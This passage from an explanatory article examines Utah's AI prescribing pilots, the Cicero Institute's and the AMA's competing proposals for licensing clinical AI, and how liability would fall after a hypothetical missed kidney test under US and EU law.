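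Criticism led to changes in the pilot. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed in a May memorandum to remove flecainide and to ask patients about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. Patients on those drugs would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. A joint working group of the board and the office now discusses new pilots before the state approves them.

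### Nolla and first prescriptions for acne

The rules for Nolla are stricter than Doctronic's original ones. Its task is also harder, because the AI has to diagnose the patient and choose a treatment, whereas a clinician has already done both for a patient asking for a renewal.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Diagnose acne and write the first prescription |
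| Drugs | About 190 | A few low-risk treatments applied to the skin |
| First stage | A physician approves each renewal | Two physicians approve each prescription |
| Condition for moving on | 250 prescriptions in a drug group and the office's approval | At least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions over hundreds of cases |
| Second stage | Physicians review every renewal afterwards, for 1,000 patients | Physicians review cases afterwards, every week |
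| Final stage | Review of 5–10% each month | Review of at least 10% each month |

Doctronic's original contract listed agreement with physicians as a benchmark but set no pass mark. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement rate would fail Nolla's test, and even the more generous figure of 97 percent would fall short of the 98 percent that Legion needs to leave its first stage.

The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla may not treat anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Acne was a sensible place to start, since the wrong cream will usually do less harm than the wrong heart drug.

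The requirement to miss no exclusions partly makes up for the weakness of agreement rates, but few patients may need to be excluded. Suppose 30 of the first 300 patients should be excluded, and the software catches all 30. By the 3/n rule, it could still be missing up to about 10 percent of such patients. The requirement also covers only the dangers that someone thought to list.

The final sample is better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If Nolla writes 2,000 prescriptions a month, physicians will review 200 of them. They would see about ten errors a month if 5 percent of prescriptions were wrong. But if 1 in 1,000 contained a serious error, they would see one about every five months, and by then ten patients would have received a bad prescription.

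The state therefore relies more on reports of harm to detect rare errors. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. Outside auditors will also examine the software's decisions. These safeguards are useful, but a patient has to connect the harm with the prescription before anyone can report it.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other pilots that the state announced on the same day. August AI renews existing prescriptions for stable adults. Expect Fitness uses AI to plan exercises for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists review the plans at first. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

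### Whether the FDA has a say

A promise by Utah not to enforce its own rules does not bind the federal government. States regulate the practice of medicine and the FDA regulates medical devices, and software that prescribes arguably falls under both. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), they would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission, which some experts think the company needs.

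The FDA declined to comment in January and said the matter was outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, told Politico that the FDA might leave the matter to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or eventually require authorisation.

The federal exemption for decision support would not fit the later phases well, because a renewal could then reach the pharmacy before any physician had reviewed the reasons for it. Companies operating in several states would need an agreement in each one, unless legislatures adopt general laws for licensing clinical AI, as lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed.

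## Two proposals for licensing clinical AI and assigning blame

Utah suspends its licensing rules for one company at a time. Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would set general rules instead. The Cicero Institute, a policy group started by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license AI companies as health care providers. The AMA would authorise an AI system for a defined function but license only people to practise medicine. Neither proposal is law. They differ most over who should be responsible when a patient is injured.

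### A licence for the company

The Cicero Institute posted version 2.1 of its model bill on 25 September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a critical essay by the physician Azra Bihorac. The new version's main terms match those of the August version, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), which gives the details.

A licensed company could let its AI diagnose and treat patients and prescribe drugs, except controlled substances, without a person reviewing each case. The company would hold the licence, not the software or a physician.

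New companies would start with a provisional licence for two years, or less if they clearly met the state's benchmarks early. To get a full licence, a company would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in a similar specialty. Courts use much the same standard to decide whether a clinician was careless in a single case, so the director of the state's licensing division would have to turn it into averages to apply it to software.

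Suppose clinicians overlook 5 percent of overdue kidney tests. Software that overlooks 4 percent would do better, but it would renew the drug for 40 of every 1,000 patients whose test is overdue. If one of those 40 were injured, the company could still be liable, because the Act also applies the standard to each case.

During the provisional period, the director may limit where the company operates and how many patients it treats, or require physicians to confirm its first decisions. The limits on location and patient numbers do not apply to consenting patients who live in an area short of health professionals, have several chronic conditions, or cannot see a clinician in reasonable time, provided a physician refers them or vouches for their need.

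The director has 30 days to say whether an application is complete and then 90 days to decide. If the director misses the second deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence once an official swears that it meets the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. Under the August text, this default licence lasts only 90 days, or until the director decides, so a missed deadline could not give a company a two-year licence. A system that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year would still handle about 25,000 in 90 days.

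Restricting AI companies would be harder than admitting them. The governor appoints a nine-member advisory board and can dismiss its members at any time. Four are licensed clinicians, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as health technology, ethics or patient safety. A general rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do needs six votes, so the clinicians and the public member together would be one vote short. The director must also find substantial evidence of a risk to patients and show that no milder rule would deal with it. A rule that loosens the restrictions does not need six votes.

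Two other clauses limit liability. The first caps the damages a company pays for pain and suffering while it is in the provisional programme and substantially complies with the Act. Each state sets the amount of the cap, which does not apply to medical bills or lost earnings and does not protect a company that was grossly negligent or reckless. Under the second, the company must name a physician as medical director to oversee its safety procedures, but that role alone does not make the physician liable for the AI's decisions.

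### Who would gain from the Act

The Cicero Institute presents the Act as a remedy for shortages of clinicians, but also openly describes its commercial benefits. Its January memo, *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), promises "legal certainty for investors" and new openings for startups. The August text would also bar private insurers from refusing to pay for a necessary service only because a licensed AI provider delivered it. Bihorac points out that the bill condemns regulation that protects the economic interests of traditional professions, while its damages cap, voting rule and insurance provisions serve the interests of AI companies.

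Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* would have created a separate board of autonomous medical practice. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has since posted its *Clinical AI Services Act* as a draft for members to debate.

Nurses and physicians quoted in AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* fear that autonomous systems would take over work that licensed clinicians do now. AFT is a union that represents health workers, so it also has an interest in protecting their jobs.

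### Authority for one function

The AMA published its framework for AI agents that take on clinical functions on 13 October. A footnote that Bihorac quotes defines licensure for AI as permission to work "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises the four questions that it gives health care providers:

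1. What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
2. What evidence shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
3. What may it do, and under what conditions and oversight?
4. Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

For a system that renews prescriptions for diabetes drugs, the second answer should include how often it misses an overdue kidney test. The third might allow renewal only when the system has access to a recent kidney test result. Providers should revisit both questions as evidence accumulates, so a system could gain or lose authority.

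Despite their different labels, both proposals limit an AI to its validated use. Under the Act, a licence to renew diabetes drugs would not allow a company's AI to diagnose cancer.

The AMA answered the fourth question more fully in its 29 October brief on liability, which divides responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for what they build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also criticises vendors'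 indemnification clauses. These clauses can oblige a hospital to cover the vendor's losses, which would undo the division of responsibility the AMA wants.

On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates went further. The AMA announced its November policies under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the physician, to be liable when a defective AI product injures a patient.

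### What physicians would keep, and what they would gain

In August the AMA had set out five lasting duties of physicians in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026): to preserve patients' trust, exercise clinical judgement, lead changes in medical practice, oversee the responsible use of technology, and train the next generation. The AMA says the aim is not to keep every task physicians do now. But the list is too broad to help much in deciding whether a physician must see a routine renewal. The framework's question about evidence is more useful for that.

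The AMA represents people who could lose work to AI and be sued when it fails. Its proposals would keep physicians in charge of medical practice while moving some liability elsewhere. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the request as a shield. In comments on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA has argued that fear of liability makes physicians hesitate to adopt AI. That may be true, but it doesn't establish how much protection physicians should get.

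Not all of the association's interests favour more work for physicians. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes the association's proposal for codes that would let hospitals bill for certain analyses done by algorithms rather than physicians. Nursing groups object that bedside nurses still have no billing codes of their own.

### A missed kidney test

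In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old man takes metformin for diabetes. Patients on the drug should have a kidney test at least once a year, because weak kidneys clear it poorly and acid can then build up in the blood. His last test was 20 months ago. An autonomous system should send his renewal request to a physician, but instead renews the prescription itself for 90 days. A test would have shown the drug was no longer safe for him. Six weeks later he is in intensive care. His medical bills and lost earnings come to $200,000, and a jury values his pain and suffering at $600,000.

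| | Whom he could sue | Who could face discipline | Who would have to change the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero's Act | The licensed company | The company | The company |
| AMA's approach | Whoever controlled the cause | Physicians, under existing rules | The developer or health system |
| Present US law | The named prescriber, the clinic and perhaps the developer | The prescriber | Whoever a court or regulator orders to |
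| EU directive | The software's manufacturer | Nobody, under the directive | Nobody, under the directive |

### The case under the two proposals

Under Cicero's Act, the company is the obvious defendant. Because the patient relied on its service, it owed him the same duty of care as a human provider would. He must still prove that a reasonable clinician would have checked his kidneys and that the failure to do so injured him, but both are fairly easy to prove here.

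Collecting the money may be harder. If the state caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, the patient gets $450,000 instead of $800,000. The Act requires malpractice insurance, with example limits of $1 million per claim and $3 million in total. Those limits might be enough for one physician, but a software fault can recur with every similar patient. If it injures ten people equally badly, their claims come to $4.5 million even with the cap, which exceeds the $3 million total. The Act requires companies to allow for the number of patients they treat, so the state should probably require much more coverage than the example.

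The director could fine the company, restrict its licence or revoke it. Suspending the licence would protect every other patient at once, which disciplining one physician could not do. But no individual would necessarily lose the right to practise, whereas an engineer who seals a bad design can lose theirs. If the director wanted to require every AI company to check a recent kidney test before renewing a metformin prescription, that could count as a restriction on their practice and need six votes from the board.

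The company must keep the decision rules and instructions of each software version for two years, so that inspectors can replay what happened. This requirement does not cover components the company cannot access, such as the internal workings of another firm's language model. If the error arose there, the records might show the question and the answer but not why the model did not take the test date into account.

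Under the AMA's approach, liability depends on what caused the error. The developer is responsible if it never included a rule about kidney tests, and the health system is responsible if it failed to connect its laboratory records. A physician who never saw the renewal could not exercise judgement about it, so the brief's principle would protect them. A physician who had to approve 400 renewals a day might claim the same protection.

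That division is fair in theory, but the patient cannot see the software or the contracts, so his lawyer would probably sue every party and let them argue about the cause. The AMA's documents also create no new disciplinary body. The health system could narrow the AI's authority or switch it off, and the developer could repair it, but a state would need other laws to make them do so.

### What American courts would do now

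To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that a clinician owed them care, fell below the accepted standard and caused the injury. The patient would most naturally sue the physician named on the prescription. A physician who never saw the request may still have a poor defence, because lending their name to prescriptions they haven't seen could itself be careless. An expert on a panel reported by Medical Economics said physicians who use AI should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes".

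Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include the use of AI. A physician could then be sued for following a bad recommendation or for ignoring a good one. The AMA's November policy deals with the second risk.

The patient could also bring a product liability claim against the developer, arguing that software without a working kidney check was defective. The developer might reply that it supplied a service, not a product, and courts have not always treated software as a product. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, however, a court allowed a claim that a defective interface in drug-management software had misled physicians. The American Council on Science and Health describes that case in an account of a review of 51 software lawsuits. All 51 involved a person in the loop, so they are a weak guide to a renewal that nobody read.

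In most states, the company might be breaking the law just by letting software prescribe. Pennsylvania's medical board sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in May 2026 over a character that called itself a psychiatrist and gave an invalid licence number, according to National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026). The board asked a court to order the company to stop, since there was no licence to suspend. Legal 500's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) concludes that even states that let AI deliver some care expect licensed people to remain accountable for it.

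### What changes in Europe on 9 December

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If the same injury happened in Germany, the patient would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Renewing metformin without a recent kidney test would make a strong case that the software was defective.

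The directive also helps patients prove their claims. Once a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

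A manufacturer generally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but it cannot use that defence if an update under its control removed the kidney check. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim against its importer or authorised representative.

The directive does not make a hospital liable merely for using the software, and national law still governs negligence claims against hospitals and physicians. The directive also does not cover professional discipline or device repairs, which are matters for medical boards and device regulators. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that the separate AI Act requires organisations using high-risk AI to monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Patients have three years to claim after they learn of the injury, the defect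 and who is liable, so the logs may be deleted before a patient sues.

The European rules are probably the best of the four for this patient. He has a clear defendant, as under Cicero's Act, but he doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the court can help him if the manufacturer hides its records.

### Is one responsible company enough?

The Cicero Institute's best argument is that patients already use AI for medical advice, often with no insured provider responsible for it. In a short summary of the Act, the institute argues that licensing would bring these services under supervision and give patients somebody to sue. A single licensed company is also easier to hold responsible than a developer, a hospital and a physician who blame one another.

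Supporters of autonomy can add that a physician's review sometimes makes the result worse, as it did with the skin-disease assistant CORA. The *JAMA* article co-written by Zeke Emanuel makes the same point. His co-authors include the investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

But the Act would leave out much of the problem it is meant to fix. Under the August text, AI that suggests possible diagnoses directly to patients needs no licence if their condition is chronic or not critical. Many consumer chatbots would therefore remain unlicensed, without the insurance that Cicero promises.

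The patient's right to sue also does not depend on the parts of the Act that favour companies. A state could license the company, require adequate insurance and make it legally responsible without capping damages or requiring six votes for a safety rule. It could also publish the annual performance reports, which the August text requires companies to submit but does not require anyone to publish. Those changes would answer much of the criticism, though some companies might then decide the market was not worth entering.

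The AMA has a good argument for dividing responsibility. If a hospital disconnects the laboratory records, making the developer pay does little to stop the next hospital from doing the same. Holding each party liable for what it controls gives it a reason to fix its own part and avoids blaming physicians for errors they had no chance to catch.

Under the AMA's principle, lawyers may need years to establish who controlled what. A state could let the patient recover full damages from the organisation that provided the AI service, which could then reclaim a share from the developer. The two would divide the cost according to that principle, but the patient would not have to wait for them to do so.

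Its proposed protection for physicians who decline AI advice has a similar problem. Physicians without protection may follow advice they distrust because a refusal looks worse in court. But too much protection would give them less reason to consider good advice, and clinicians in the Nairobi trial already ignored much of it. Protecting only refusals that the physician explained in the record would address both problems better than blanket immunity.

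### The medical boards

On 12 November, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline physicians, released the proceedings of a joint forum with the AMA. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026) reports that the proceedings set out priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. These priorities do not bind any state board or establish who would pay for the missed kidney test.

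Some physicians wanted a stricter approach. The AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), received in March, called for model legislation to stop the federation from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Cicero's Act would largely bypass the medical boards anyway. Its licensing director would have exclusive authority over AI companies, and the boards could not discipline a physician merely for relying on one.
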